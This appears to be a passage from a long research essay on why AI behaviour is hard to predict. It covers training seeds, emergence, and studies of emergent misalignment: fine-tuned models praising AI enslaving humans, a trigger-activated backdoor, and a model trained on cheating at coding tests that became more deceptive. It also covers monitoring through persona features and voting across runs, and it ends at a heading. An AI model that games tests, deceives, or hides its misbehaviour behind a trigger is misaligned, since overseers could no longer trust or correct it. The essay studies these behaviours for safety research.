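Explaining an ability after it appears is easier than predicting it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) tried to predict in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, using 270 small models that judged strings of parentheses. The models could learn to check either that the numbers of opening and closing parentheses matched or that the parentheses were properly nested. Both rules gave the same answers on the training data, but they give different answers on a string such as ")(", which has equal numbers of each but isn't properly nested.

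All 270 models were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but they fell into groups that followed different rules on unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues could predict a model's rule from its attention patterns on familiar strings. Models with attention heads that tracked nesting usually followed the nesting rule.

Some of these heads worked against the rule that their presence predicted. When the researchers made attention uniform, models with one type of head became better at rejecting strings that weren't nested. So the heads indicated which rule a model had learned, but didn't cause it to follow that rule. An evaluator might still use such a sign as a warning, but would have to learn what it means from many models whose behaviour is already known.

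van der Wal and colleagues looked for warning signs in the weights. They used simple statistics, such as the average size and spread of the weights, to divide training into a series of states. Two of their ten 410-million-weight models performed unusually badly. Both had departed from the normal sequence of states long before their scores dropped. However, the method could reliably predict final scores only after about 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps, when most of the cost had already been paid. It also had only two bad models to learn from.

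Some changes come at a much more regular time. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) gives a formula for the number of training steps before induction heads form:

U = e^13.54 × b^−0.47 × c^−0.589

Here b is the number of texts in each training batch and c is the length of each text in tokens. Doubling the batch size reduces the number of steps by about 28%, and doubling the text length by about 33%. When results were averaged over three seeds, the formula accounted for about 97% of the variation between setups. So an abrupt change can be quite predictable if researchers have studied the mechanism behind it.

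Kendiukhov argues that following a model's internals during training could let developers intervene before a harmful tendency becomes established. The results so far support this more as a research goal than as a working safeguard, because researchers in these experiments knew which abilities they were looking for, and most were very simple.

### What small models can show about frontier models

The training loss varies little between seeds. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) reports a standard deviation of about 0.008 for models with 300 million weights, even when both the starting weights and the data order changed. This helps explain why a developer can forecast the loss of a large model from a few smaller ones.

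Task scores can vary more. *Physics of Language Models* (2025) reports that benchmark accuracy varied greatly across eight seeds of a model with 1.3 billion weights, and still varied substantially when the researchers kept the data order fixed. Models with similar average accuracy can also answer the same questions differently. Among the Pythia models, accuracy was usually consistent across seeds, but van der Wal and colleagues found only moderate agreement on individual questions, with a Cohen's kappa of about 0.5.

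In *Quantifying Variance in Evaluation Benchmarks*, Madaan, Singh and colleagues (2024) trained ten models with 7 billion weights each, changing only the starting weights. The standard deviation of their scores ranged from about 0.2 to 2.2 points, depending on the benchmark. But on the standard version of MMLU, all ten were still close to chance when training ended at 210 billion tokens. The scores of a single model with 13 billion weights jumped on the same test at around 800 billion tokens, on both accuracy and a continuous measure. The ten smaller models were not trained long enough to show whether the timing of such a jump depends on the seed.

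Few researchers have the compute to repeat training at larger sizes. *Do Orthogonality Constraints Help Language-Model Training Beyond Sphere Optimization?* (2026) notes that comparisons between models with 1 to 8 billion weights often use a single training run per method. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) explains that its experiments on models with 3 billion weights already used about 1.07 trillion tokens, so repeating all of them was infeasible.

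Fine-tuning takes less compute to repeat. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), researchers fine-tuned a 35-billion-weight model three times to reason in Greek. Accuracy varied more between seeds than with any change they made to the data or method. The standard deviation was 4.4 points, though with only three models the true value could be anywhere from 2.3 to 27.7. All three models reasoned in Greek, so the seed affected accuracy much more than the language of reasoning.

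Frontier models, the most capable ones at a given time, are far larger than any of these, and developers generally train each one from scratch only once. The small-model results don't show how much a frontier model's abilities depend on its seed. Li and colleagues expect larger models to vary less but still to vary, and the Pythia results also suggest that models learn a given ability more reliably as they get larger. This is somewhat reassuring about abilities that smaller models already have, but much less so about an ability that is only just within a frontier model's reach, because the chance of learning it might still be well below 100%.

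A developer who trains one such model and finds no sign of a dangerous ability has evidence about that model, but can't conclude that the ability is impossible at its size, because training the same design with a different seed could produce a model that has it. If 20% of models trained the same way would have the ability, a developer who trained only one would find no sign of it four times out of five.

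## Fine-tuning on insecure code that changed unrelated answers

Developers often fine-tune a finished model on a narrow task, expecting it to learn the task and otherwise stay much the same. In February 2025, researchers reported that after they fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o to write code with security flaws, it began giving harmful answers to questions that had nothing to do with code. They called this emergent misalignment. A misaligned model is one whose behaviour conflicts with human values or with what its developers intended. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, Nature, 2026) describes the experiment and later tests.

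### The training data and the control groups

The training set contained 6,000 requests for help with code. Each answer consisted only of code with a security flaw and did not warn the user about it. In one example, the code copies a file and then gives everyone on the computer permission to change it.

After fine-tuning, the model wrote insecure code in response to more than 80% of new coding requests. The researchers asked it eight unrelated questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and sampled its answers at temperature 1. They had GPT-4o score each answer for harm and excluded incoherent ones. The fine-tuned model gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, while the original GPT-4o never did. Some answers included claims that AI should enslave humans, praise for Nazi ideology or illegal advice. The rate of misaligned answers was about 50% with the newer GPT-4.1.

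Three control groups helped narrow down the cause. One was trained on secure code, another on examples of complying with harmful requests, and a third on the same insecure code, but with the user asking for it, for instance to teach a security class. None of the three showed similar misalignment. The third group shows that the flawed code alone isn't enough to cause it. Betley and colleagues suggest that the misalignment depends on the apparent intention behind the answers.

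Training data without words can also make a model misaligned. The researchers told GPT-4o to be evil and had it continue sequences of numbers. They then removed that instruction from the 14,927 resulting examples and fine-tuned another copy of the model on them. The examples included numbers with bad associations, such as 666. The fine-tuned copy gave misaligned answers, most often when a question had the same format as the training data.

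Before publishing, the team asked AI safety researchers to rate how surprising various possible results would be. The respondents rated the actual results as highly surprising, according to The Decoder's *Training AI on bad code makes it admire Hitler*. Owain Evans, who supervised the project, told 80,000 Hours that they had not expected the result and did not know the team had already found it. He called it a little survey, so it can't show how many experts would have been surprised, but it is better evidence than asking people afterwards whether they had expected the result.

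Betley and colleagues chose the word "emergent" partly because the effect is nearly absent in weaker models. But the effect came from changing one model's training data, so a scaling law fitted to smaller models would not have predicted it unless those models had been trained on the same data.

### A systematic cause with random-looking results

The fine-tuned GPT-4o answered most questions normally. In a 2025 talk on *Emergent Misalignment*, Evans described it as "sometimes being aligned, sometimes being misaligned". Later models trained on bad medical, financial or sports advice were also inconsistent. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) tested three of them, with eight answers to each of 168 prompts, and reports that between 27% and 35% of the answers were misaligned.

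If every question had a 20% chance of drawing a harmful answer, an evaluator who asked one of them five times would see only normal answers about a third of the time. The model's error-incoherence would be 0.8, so most of its error would count as variance. The true figure is lower because the rates differ between questions. Yet the cause was systematic, since the behaviour appeared with one set of training data and not with the controls. The fine-tuning set the probability of a harmful answer, and sampling then determined which answers were harmful.

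The researchers also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain trigger appeared in the request. This model gave misaligned answers only when the trigger was present, so repeating ordinary questions would not reveal the problem.

To see when the behaviour develops, Betley and colleagues tested versions of Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct saved every ten training steps. After about 40 steps, the probability of misaligned choices kept rising in models trained on insecure code but levelled off or fell in those trained on secure code. The rise was steady, unlike the abrupt shifts in attention patterns when small models learn to copy. The models also kept improving at the coding task during this period, so stopping training early would not have been a simple fix.

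### Explaining the change from the model's internals

Knowledge of a model's internals could help researchers explain this behaviour after they have seen it, detect it in a trained model, or predict it before training. Success at one doesn't guarantee success at the others.

In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation inside GPT-4o, whose activations they could examine because they worked at OpenAI. They first showed that fine-tuning on wrong answers about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects also caused the effect. Subtly wrong answers caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong ones.

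They then used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks activations down into simpler parts:

a ≈ Σᵢ fᵢ dᵢ

Here a is the list of activations at one position in the text. Each dᵢ is a fixed direction, called a feature, and fᵢ is how strongly that feature is active. Most fᵢ are zero at any position, which makes it easier to work out what each feature represents. The autoencoder had 2.1 million features, learned from activations in GPT-4o's middle layer.

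The researchers ran GPT-4o on 44 prompts before and after fine-tuning and picked the 1,000 features whose average activity had risen most. To find out which of these affected behaviour, they steered the model, meaning that they changed its activations while it was writing:

a′ = a + s dᵢ

A positive s strengthens the feature and a negative s weakens it. The researchers limited s so that no more than 10% of the answers became incoherent. Within that limit, ten features could make the original model misaligned when strengthened and reduce misalignment in the fine-tuned models when weakened.

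The most powerful feature was one they named the "toxic persona". In ordinary text, it was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Several other features were linked to sarcasm or satire. Wang and colleagues think GPT-4o learned to imitate many kinds of character from its original training text. A malicious character is more likely than a helpful one to write insecure code, so fine-tuning on such code strengthens the features for malicious characters, and the model then imitates their other behaviour too. Evans gives a similar explanation and adds that nothing in the fine-tuning data pushes the model to stay helpful on other subjects.

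Some later results support this. Betley and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a base model, so the effect does not depend on the training that turns a model into an assistant. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, found similar features in four openly available models. Steering with individual features raised misalignment to as much as 62% in normal models and returned it close to its original rate in misaligned ones. The researchers also searched a million web documents for text connected with these features and found recurring stories about villains and domination. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes finding a set of persona directions before any misaligned version of the model existed and checking their effects against random directions.

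But a single "evil" direction may not account for every case. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai and colleagues, 2026) compared the misalignment directions of models trained on different data, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for unrelated ones. In one model, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice had an average similarity of 0.77, compared with −0.04 for bad medical advice and insecure code. Removing the insecure-code direction from the model trained on bad medical advice made it more misaligned. Changing only the format of the training data, by rewriting advice as code or code as advice, reduced misalignment by 52.5% on average.

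Li and colleagues conclude that the persona explanation is wrong. That seems too strong, because changing one feature in the steering experiments did change the behaviour. Wang and colleagues had also found that different training data activated different mixtures of features, and that insecure code activated the most unusual mixture. It seems more likely that several features contribute and that the training data determines which ones.

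### How little retraining reversed it

Wang and colleagues took the GPT-4o model trained on insecure code and fine-tuned it again on secure code, four examples at a time. After 35 steps, its misalignment score had fallen to 0.1%, which came from a single ambiguous answer. Those steps add up to 140 examples, although the paper gives the total as 120 in one place and 200 in another. Fine-tuning on correct health advice instead lowered the score to 0.5%. On a wider set of tests, some misaligned behaviours had not fully returned to their original levels after 180 steps.

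A later replication suggests such recoveries can be misleading. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct alternately on risky and safe financial advice. Forty safe examples seemed enough to correct the model, which then resisted a second round of risky advice. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. When the researchers matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the corrected model could become misaligned again.

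They also tested an internal sign from earlier work, a sudden turn in the direction of the weights during fine-tuning, and found that it did not consistently match changes in behaviour. These results mean that a developer shouldn't treat a quick improvement in test scores as proof that retraining has removed the problem. They don't overturn the OpenAI findings, because they concern a different model and different data.

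### Detecting a change that tests miss

The toxic persona feature could also help to detect misalignment. Among the models that Wang and colleagues examined, the increase in the feature's activity separated every misaligned model from every aligned one. This separation is less surprising because they had ranked the features by how much their activity rose in nine misaligned models of the same kind.

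In a better test, they fine-tuned GPT-4o on sets in which only some of the answers were bad. For health advice, misalignment appeared in the test answers when 25% of the data was bad, but for code it appeared only at 75%. The toxic persona feature was already clearly more active at 5%, when the misalignment score was still zero.

The researchers also trained GPT-4o on examples of cheating at coding tasks, such as skipping the tests that check the code. This model scored 0% on the main misalignment test, but the feature was more active in it than in a model trained on honest solutions. Other tests then showed that the cheating model was more deceptive.

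In each case, the feature revealed something the standard test had missed. But the researchers compared whole models before and after fine-tuning. They did not measure how reliably the feature could flag a single harmful answer while a model was writing it, or how often it would raise false alarms in everyday use.

### Predicting the effect of training data

A forecast made before fine-tuning would let a developer fix the data without creating a misaligned model first. One possible tool comes from *Persona Vectors*, a 2025 paper from Anthropic. As Li and colleagues describe it, the method runs a model with instructions to be evil and again with instructions to be kind, then takes the difference in activations:

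v = average activation when told to be evil − average activation when told to be kind

The resulting vector, v, is a direction for the trait. Betley and colleagues report that adding or subtracting such vectors, during training or while the model is answering, can change the level of emergent misalignment.

In principle, a developer could also use v to screen training data. The projection of an example's activations a onto v is

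a · v / ‖v‖

where ‖v‖ is the length of v. This measures how far the example points in the direction of the trait. If v is (3, 4), an example with activations (2, 1) has a projection of 2, and one with (−1, 1) has a projection of 0.2. A set of examples with unusually high projections would be a warning that training on them may strengthen the trait.

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, tested a related method that does not require choosing a trait in advance. They averaged the activations that the training data produced in the original model, added a multiple of this average to the model's activations on test questions, and looked at how its answers changed. This took roughly a tenth to a quarter of the computing time of fine-tuning. The table shows results for Qwen3-14B with training data that seemed harmless but was designed to create a preference.

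| Preference | Before fine-tuning | Forecast | After fine-tuning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pandas | 13.4% | 25.8% | 30.0% |
| The UK | 5.4% | 13.0% | 11.2% |
| Ronald Reagan | 9.4% | 22.0% | 98.4% |
| New York City | 75.8% | 83.0% | 3.4% |

The forecasts for pandas and the UK were good. The Reagan forecast had the right direction but was far too low, and the New York City forecast had the wrong direction. The researchers also tried several multiples and reported the best result, which a developer making a real forecast couldn't do. For code, they forecast an unsafe-answer rate of about 45% after training on either secure or insecure examples. The actual rates were 47.9% for secure code and 45.4% for insecure. This test used prompts designed to provoke unsafe answers, which may be why it didn't show the difference that Betley and colleagues found with ordinary questions.

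Li and colleagues tried to predict which prompts would be most affected. They took 822 real user prompts that could plausibly receive a harmful answer and measured how far each was from the training data in the original model's activations:

distance = 1 − cosine similarity between the prompt and the average training example

After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. Across 12 combinations of model and training data, the average rank correlation between distance and harm was −0.73, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ranking. Predictions for single prompts would be less accurate, because each data point averaged up to 20 prompts and the researchers reported the layer that worked best. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also found that activations before fine-tuning could help predict how well aligned a model's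 answers would be afterwards.

A developer cannot use these distances to tell whether the training data is dangerous, since every dataset is closer to some prompts than to others. In *Alignment Forecasting*, Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026) addressed that question by fine-tuning 17 models on 32 datasets and using multiple-choice questions to check for 16 kinds of failure, such as deception and flattery. They tried to forecast whether a given dataset would clearly increase a given failure in a given model. They tested the forecasts on the five most capable models and on datasets that they had not used to develop the method.

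In the best method, a language model reads the training data and rates how strongly it encourages bad behaviour. A simple formula combines these ratings with how often the failure appeared in earlier experiments and how often the target model already chose the bad answers. Given one case in which the failure increased and one in which it didn't, this method gives the first a higher probability about 80% of the time. Leading models that forecast the outcome directly, from 100 of the training examples and a description of the target model and the failure, did so 48% to 65% of the time, where 50% is chance.

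On a test set with equal numbers of both outcomes, the method was right 69.7% of the time. In the original set, only about 22% of cases were real increases. At that rate, only about 39% of the method's warnings would be correct, assuming it is equally accurate for both outcomes. A developer could still use it to choose which datasets to examine more closely, but couldn't rely on it to approve or reject them.

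The method also doesn't use the target model's activations. Its results are encouraging because they show that people can predict some misalignment by examining the data, but they don't show that people need to know the model's internals. The experiments only fine-tuned models on about 1,000 examples, and multiple-choice answers may not match behaviour in real conversations. When Chen and colleagues used the forecasts to remove suspect examples from a real dataset, they found no clear benefit in simulated conversations.

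### Larger and newer models

The effect may be worse in larger models. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) compares 13 models fine-tuned on insecure code and finds a correlation of 0.67 between size and the amount of misalignment. The largest, DeepSeek-V3.1 (671 billion weights), was affected most, and the smallest hardly at all. Models with more than 200 billion weights account for most of the correlation, and one smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, became slightly better aligned.

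Other training data can cause the same effect in much smaller models. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI cite work in which a model with 14 billion weights gave misaligned answers 40% of the time. Any minimum size for the effect therefore depends on the data as well as the model.

*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) tests eight openly available models for eight kinds of misaligned behaviour. The two newest, Gemma 4-31B and Qwen3.8-27B, were the least affected, but vulnerability didn't fall steadily from older to newer models. Two other models lost more than five percentage points on tests of ability, so some of their apparent misalignment may be poor performance.

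### Features found for one behaviour may miss another

An obvious objection to the OpenAI study is that the researchers already had prompts that reliably produced the bad behaviour, and used them both to find the features and to confirm their effects. An auditor looking for a behaviour that nobody has noticed would have no such prompts.

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI tested part of this objection. They repeated the search without the misalignment prompts, using only the fine-tuning data to see which features became more active. The toxic persona and three sarcasm features were still among the top 100. A person who read examples of the text that activated each feature might therefore have noticed the problem. But they did not check whether someone could work out which of the 100 features affected behaviour without having a test for that behaviour.

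In the cheating model, greater activity in the toxic persona feature, which was already known, was a useful sign that something was wrong. But strengthening that feature in GPT-4o did not make the model more likely to give confident answers to questions that required a tool it didn't have, while strengthening another feature, linked to deception, did. The researchers found the deception feature only by running a new search with prompts that tested for deceptive behaviour.

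The case was also easy because the fine-tuning was brief and its data narrow, so the change was probably one of the largest differences between the two models. A developer's full training process is much longer and changes many things at once, most of them harmless.

Methods that read the training data have a similar weakness, because users must tell Chen and colleagues' forecaster which failure to look for. Chen and colleagues suggest predicting instead whether a dataset will cause any misalignment. To test this, they propose developing the forecaster without some kinds of failure and checking whether it still flags the data that causes them, but they have not yet run this test.

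## What the cases share, and whether any of the unpredictability is fundamental

The table compares the seven cases. Its last two columns show what someone would have needed to know to predict each result and how they could have learned it.

| Case | Held fixed | Varied | Explanation | Information needed | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Feynman prompt at temperature zero | Model, prompt, settings | Other users' requests, and so the batch size | Rounding, which acts like a weak form of sampling | Which batches the server processed | A log and a rerun, or slower kernels |
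| Coding agents | Agent, tasks, temperature | Random draws, rounding, tool results | Mostly sampling, with rounding at temperature zero | The success rate on each task | Several runs of every task |
| Rare harmful answers | Model | Queries and sampled answers | Unknown internals for which queries are risky, sampling for which answers are harmful | The elicitation probability of each query | Many samples per query, then extrapolation |
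| Errors of reasoning models | Model and question | Sampled answers, and some of the prompts | Sampling for scattered errors, unknown internals for repeated ones | How often the model gives each answer | At least 30 answers per question |
| GPT-4 and smaller models | Training method | Training compute | Emergence, where extrapolation fails | Results from smaller models | A small fraction of GPT-4's compute, but more for abilities that small models lack |
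| Small models from many seeds | Design and training data | Training seed and model size | Emergence combined with chance in training | The share of models that succeed at each size | Hundreds of training runs |
| Insecure code | Original model | Fine-tuning data | Unknown internals | How the data changes the internals | Fine-tuning a copy and testing it |

Sampling makes any single answer uncertain, but repeated runs can show how often a model gives a particular answer. Without the sampling seed and the full setup, nobody can predict whether a coding agent will fix a particular bug on its next run, but ten runs give a rough estimate of how often it will.

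Repeated sampling is much less useful when the missing information is about the model itself. An evaluator can sample 1,000 answers to one query without learning which other queries trigger harmful answers. OpenAI could have measured very precisely how often the original GPT-4o gave each kind of answer and still not have known how fine-tuning on 6,000 examples of insecure code would change it. This uncertainty is epistemic, because the weights determine the triggers, and the weights, data and training procedure together determine the effects of fine-tuning.

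An ability that appears abruptly can depend partly on chance and still have a mechanism that researchers can find. For example, the training seed helps determine whether and when a small model learns to copy a sequence, but the model's attention patterns explain how it copies.

In several of the cases, the most reliable way to predict a result was to run the model or a copy of it. Better theory might eventually make this unnecessary. But even for some much simpler systems, there may be no quicker way to find out what will happen than to run them, however well someone understands them.

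### Why strong emergence is unlikely

Chalmers (2002), in *Varieties of Emergence*, defines strong emergence as the case where facts about a system don't follow from facts about its parts, even in principle. He argues that it would require new fundamental laws of nature, and he thinks consciousness is the only clear example. One of his arguments is that a colour-blind scientist with complete physical knowledge of the brain still couldn't deduce what it is like to see red.

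By contrast, he lists neural networks among the systems whose high-level behaviour someone could deduce from the low-level rules, perhaps with great difficulty. Language models fit this description. They compute token scores from the prompt using only arithmetic and a few fixed functions, and anyone with the weights can do the calculation. A model with 175 billion weights needs roughly one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token. A person who did one operation per second would need about 11,000 years to produce one token, but every step would follow from the one before.

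Random draws don't change this. *Weak Emergence* (Bedau, 1997) treats each chance event as an external condition, like a system's starting state. Once the draws are known, the weights and the prompt determine the text.

Consciousness wouldn't necessarily make a model's answers unpredictable either. Chalmers distinguishes emergent qualities from emergent behaviour. If a language model were conscious, facts about its experience might not follow from physical facts, but the arithmetic would still determine the text it produces.

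### Systems that someone has to run

Bedau's weak emergence is a more plausible limit on prediction. A system's behaviour is weakly emergent in his sense if it can be derived from the system's parts only by simulation. Chalmers uses the same term for anything unexpected given the low-level principles, which makes it depend on the observer. Bedau intends it as a fact about the system, so even a being that could calculate at any speed would have to go through the steps.

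His main example is the Game of Life, which takes place on a grid of cells that are either alive or dead. At each step, a dead cell comes to life if exactly three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a living cell survives if two or three are. Some patterns are easy to predict, such as a two-by-two block, which never changes because each of its cells has three living neighbours. A five-cell pattern called the R pentomino grows irregularly and throws off small moving patterns. It settles down after 1,103 steps, but as far as anyone knew when Bedau wrote, the only way to find out whether it would grow forever was to run it.

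The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a system computationally irreducible if there is no shortcut to predicting its behavior. Israeli and Goldenfeld explain in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* that finding the state of such a system after a million steps takes no less work than calculating all million steps. Wolfram suggested that such systems are why complex phenomena in nature seem so hard to model. Bedau's *Downward Causation and the Autonomy of Weak Emergence* treats computational irreducibility and weak emergence as the same thing.

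*Strengthening Weak Emergence* reports the objection that Bedau's concept describes only the limits of our knowledge, but defends a metaphysical reading. The dispute matters little for predicting a model's answer, which requires running the model either way.

It is harder to say whether language models are irreducible. Part of the evidence for the Game of Life is a mathematical proof. Patterns in the grid can act as a general-purpose computer. No algorithm can decide for every computer program whether it will eventually stop (the halting problem), so none can decide for every starting pattern whether it will settle down.

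This proof relies on unlimited space and time, whereas a chatbot's prompts and answers have a maximum length. In principle, someone could find every prompt that triggers a particular answer at temperature zero by trying them all, but in practice there are far too many, even among prompts of only 20 tokens. An agent with unlimited storage and no limit on its number of steps would be more like the Game of Life.

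Murialdo, Cespedes and Cifuentes, in *A deductive argument for strong emergence based on the Halting Problem*, draw a stronger conclusion from the same theorem. But the theorem only rules out a single method that works for every program. It doesn't rule out deriving what one particular system will do after a given number of steps, which is all that predicting a chatbot's answer requires.

There might also be partial shortcuts for language models. A smaller model trained to imitate a larger one could often predict its answers with less computation, and researchers who understood the internals better might find calculations that make no difference to the result. It is therefore plausible that a model's exact text is irreducible, but the results on simpler systems don't prove it.

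### Whether rounding makes a model truly indeterministic

*Indeterminism in Large Language Models* (Karelin, Nakajima and colleagues, 2025) argues that large models have an intrinsic indeterminism that ordinary computers lack. In this account, the network's chaotic dynamics amplify tiny rounding differences until the text changes. The paper suggests that a conversation with such a model is unrepeatable, somewhat like an organism's life, and that this might be a source of real novelty.

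In a chaotic system, a small difference grows roughly exponentially:

δ(t) = δ₀ exp(λt)

where δ₀ is the initial difference, δ(t) is the difference after t steps, and λ is its rate of growth. If the difference grows tenfold at each step, an error of 10⁻¹⁰ reaches 1 after ten steps. Making the initial measurement ten times as precise delays this by only one step, which is why detailed weather forecasts fail after a while.

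A computer stores a model's weights and prompt as exact digits, whereas forecasters can't measure the atmosphere exactly. Anyone who copies those digits and repeats the same arithmetic in the same order will get the same result, even if the calculation is chaotic. Choosing a token also removes many of the small numerical differences, unless two tokens are nearly tied. This removal helps explain why all the answers about Feynman began with the same words.

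Havlík (2025), in *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?*, calls the indeterminism of neural networks "only apparent". In theory, a trained network with fixed weights always gives the same output for the same input, and he compares its sensitivity to deterministic chaos. He also cites a study of training in which changing one starting weight by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have the same effect as replacing all of them with new random numbers. Such sensitivity is consistent both with the large differences between models trained from different seeds and with a fully determined result.

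Havlík also thinks a network's abilities are emergent, and suggests that Bedau's idea may apply to them, because training a network may be the only way to find out what it will learn. At one point he goes further and says that nobody could deduce a network's ability to generalise from a detailed description of each neuron's activity, even in principle. This is hard to reconcile with his view that the network is deterministic. The claim is false if "deduce" includes running the calculation, and if it means finding a short explanation, the claim may be true but doesn't amount to strong emergence.

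Karelin and colleagues concede that the variation has traceable sources and that deterministic algorithms exist, though these are usually slower. They doubt that complete determinism is practical for the largest models. But batch-invariant kernels had already removed the variation in the Feynman test, on a model with 235 billion weights. This result shows that the variation isn't inherent to language models, though removing it may not be practical for every large system.

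They also propose a test of whether randomness is essential to a system. Randomness has no constructive role if removing it doesn't affect the system's behaviour. They give no example of a model that lost an ability when rounding became consistent. Until someone finds one, there is little reason to think rounding noise contributes to what models can do.

Part of the disagreement depends on what counts as the system. The variation looks random if the system is only the weights and the prompt, but not if it includes the whole server and everything sent to it.

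In *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Beckers (2026) criticises a method for working out what a model would have written given a different prompt. Beckers objects that the method does not interpret language models literally, because it assumes that someone can change how the sampling process is implemented.

Which token a given random number selects can depend on the program's implementation as well as the model's weights. In the earlier example with three tokens, a random number of 0.80 selects the second token, but if the program lays out the same probabilities in reverse order, 0.80 selects the first.

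An operator could replace the sampling seed with numbers from a quantum device. On the standard view of quantum physics, nobody could then predict the draws, even with complete records. This randomness would be fundamental, but it would come from the device, not the model, and each token's probability would be unchanged.

We can measure the variation at temperature zero, whatever we call it. *Introducing Background Temperature to Characterise Hidden Randomness in Large Language Models* expresses it as an effective temperature, the "background temperature" produced by a particular hardware and software setup.

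### Why averages can be predictable when exact outputs are not

A system can be irreducible in detail and still have simple large-scale behaviour. *Prediction* (2010) gives the example of the air in an office, which contains about 10²⁵ molecules. The path of any one molecule becomes unpredictable after a few collisions, but physicists can still approximate properties of the air as a whole, such as its pressure, which depends on averages over an enormous number of molecules.

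Israeli and Goldenfeld tested how often this works in cellular automata, simple systems like the Game of Life. They used 256 kinds in which the cells form a single line and each cell's next state depends on itself and its two neighbours. They looked for a way to group cells into blocks, throw away some of the detail and still predict the blocks correctly. If a is the starting state, f the original rule, g the simpler rule and C the grouping, then after t steps of the simpler rule

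C(f^(Tt)(a)) = g^t(C(a))

where T is the number of original steps that correspond to one simpler step. Running the full system and then removing detail has to give the same result as removing detail first and running the simpler system.

One of these automata, rule 146, produces patterns that look random. Israeli and Goldenfeld grouped its cells in threes and gave each group a value of 1 if all three cells were 1, and 0 otherwise. The groups follow a very simple rule, in which a group stays at 1 only if it and both its neighbours are 1. An isolated row of 1s therefore loses a group at each end at every step, so a row of 11 groups shrinks to 9, 7, 5, 3 and 1, then disappears. Its length after t steps is 11 − 2t, or zero once this becomes negative, so there is no need to simulate the individual cells to calculate it.

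They found some simplification for 240 of the 256 automata. They didn't know whether the other 16 had none or their search was too limited. For most of the complicated ones, including rule 146, nobody had proved that the original system was irreducible. The only proven case they knew of was rule 110, and the fully predictable description they found for it was trivial. It captures only the fact that a particular sequence of five cells can appear at the start but never again. We learn little from this about what the system does, although a guarantee that some harmful behaviour will never occur would have the same form.

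We can also predict some things about a language model without knowing most of the details. If a model gives harmful answers to 20% of questions drawn from a fixed mix, the harmful share of 1,000 independent answers has a standard deviation of √(0.2 × 0.8 / 1,000), or about 1.3 percentage points. About 95% of the time, the share will be between 17.5% and 22.5%. We can predict this without knowing which answers will be harmful or why.

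A bound on a model's output can be certain even when every answer is unpredictable. If the sampling program never picks the third of the three tokens, that token has zero probability in every run, whatever the weights are. The probabilities of the other two rise to 0.73 and 0.27. Bounds like this usually rule out little, since a model that can't use one word can often express the same idea with others.

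Scaling laws, another example, predict a model's average loss from its training compute without following any individual weight. Havlík quotes researchers who compare them to the ideal gas law, which relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas without describing its molecules.

This is the kind of simplified description that Krakauer and colleagues require for emergence. They argue that a sudden jump in ability proves little, because a program can also fail until someone adds its last missing part and then suddenly work. They discuss a model trained only on legal moves in the board game Othello, which formed an internal representation of the board. Such a representation is better evidence than a jump in a score, but they point out that it may be a large collection of rough rules, and that the evidence that the model used it to choose moves was weak.

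The attention patterns behind copying in small models are a promising candidate by this standard, because a few of them account for much of the change in behaviour. But the patterns differ between prompts, so researchers don't yet have a compact, general description of the ability.

Large-scale behaviour is not always simple. Bedau compares the Game of Life with two variants. If living cells survive only with exactly three living neighbours, random starting patterns quickly shrink to a few small stable or repeating shapes. If both birth and survival require exactly two living neighbours, a disordered mass of cells almost always spreads across the grid. Finding the exact pattern in either variant still requires a simulation, but the general outcome is easy to predict. The original Game of Life has no typical outcome, and changing one cell can completely change what happens.

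People discovered these regularities by watching many simulations, and each applies to only one version of the rules. Similarly, rates measured on a language model apply only to the version tested, because fine-tuning changes the weights that determine them.

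## Which kind of unpredictability oversight should target

Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its runs, entirely at random. An operator can run it three times on every input and accept the answer that at least two runs share. The vote can go wrong only if at least two of the runs do, which has a probability of

3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³ = 0.0298%

or about 3 in 10,000. Now suppose a second agent is always wrong on a particular 1% of inputs and always right on the rest. On those inputs all three runs make the same mistake, so voting leaves the error rate at 1%.

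Rerunning the failed inputs would tell the two agents apart, just as it would distinguish the two models that gave harmful answers equally often. If half of an agent's 1% error rate is random and half is fixed, voting can't bring the rate below 0.5%.

The calculation for the first agent assumes that its runs fail independently. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail together, so multiplying their individual failure rates underestimated how often they all failed. Using a different model for each vote may help less than hoped. Hägele and colleagues cite evidence that models' errors become more alike as models become more capable.

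Voting helps more on long tasks. If each step has a 1% chance of a serious mistake, an agent has a 63% chance of making at least one in 100 steps. A vote of three runs at each step lowers that chance to 2.9%. But the operator can only use voting on steps she can hold back until the vote is done, because more runs can't undo a payment the agent has already sent or a password it has already published.

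She can instead have three runs propose the action and carry it out only if all three agree. A random mistake with a 1% chance in each run would get through at most once in a million. If each run proposes the right action 99% of the time, the rule would also block about 3% of the right actions. It wouldn't stop the second agent's mistake, because all three runs would propose the same wrong action.

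### What each measure misses and costs

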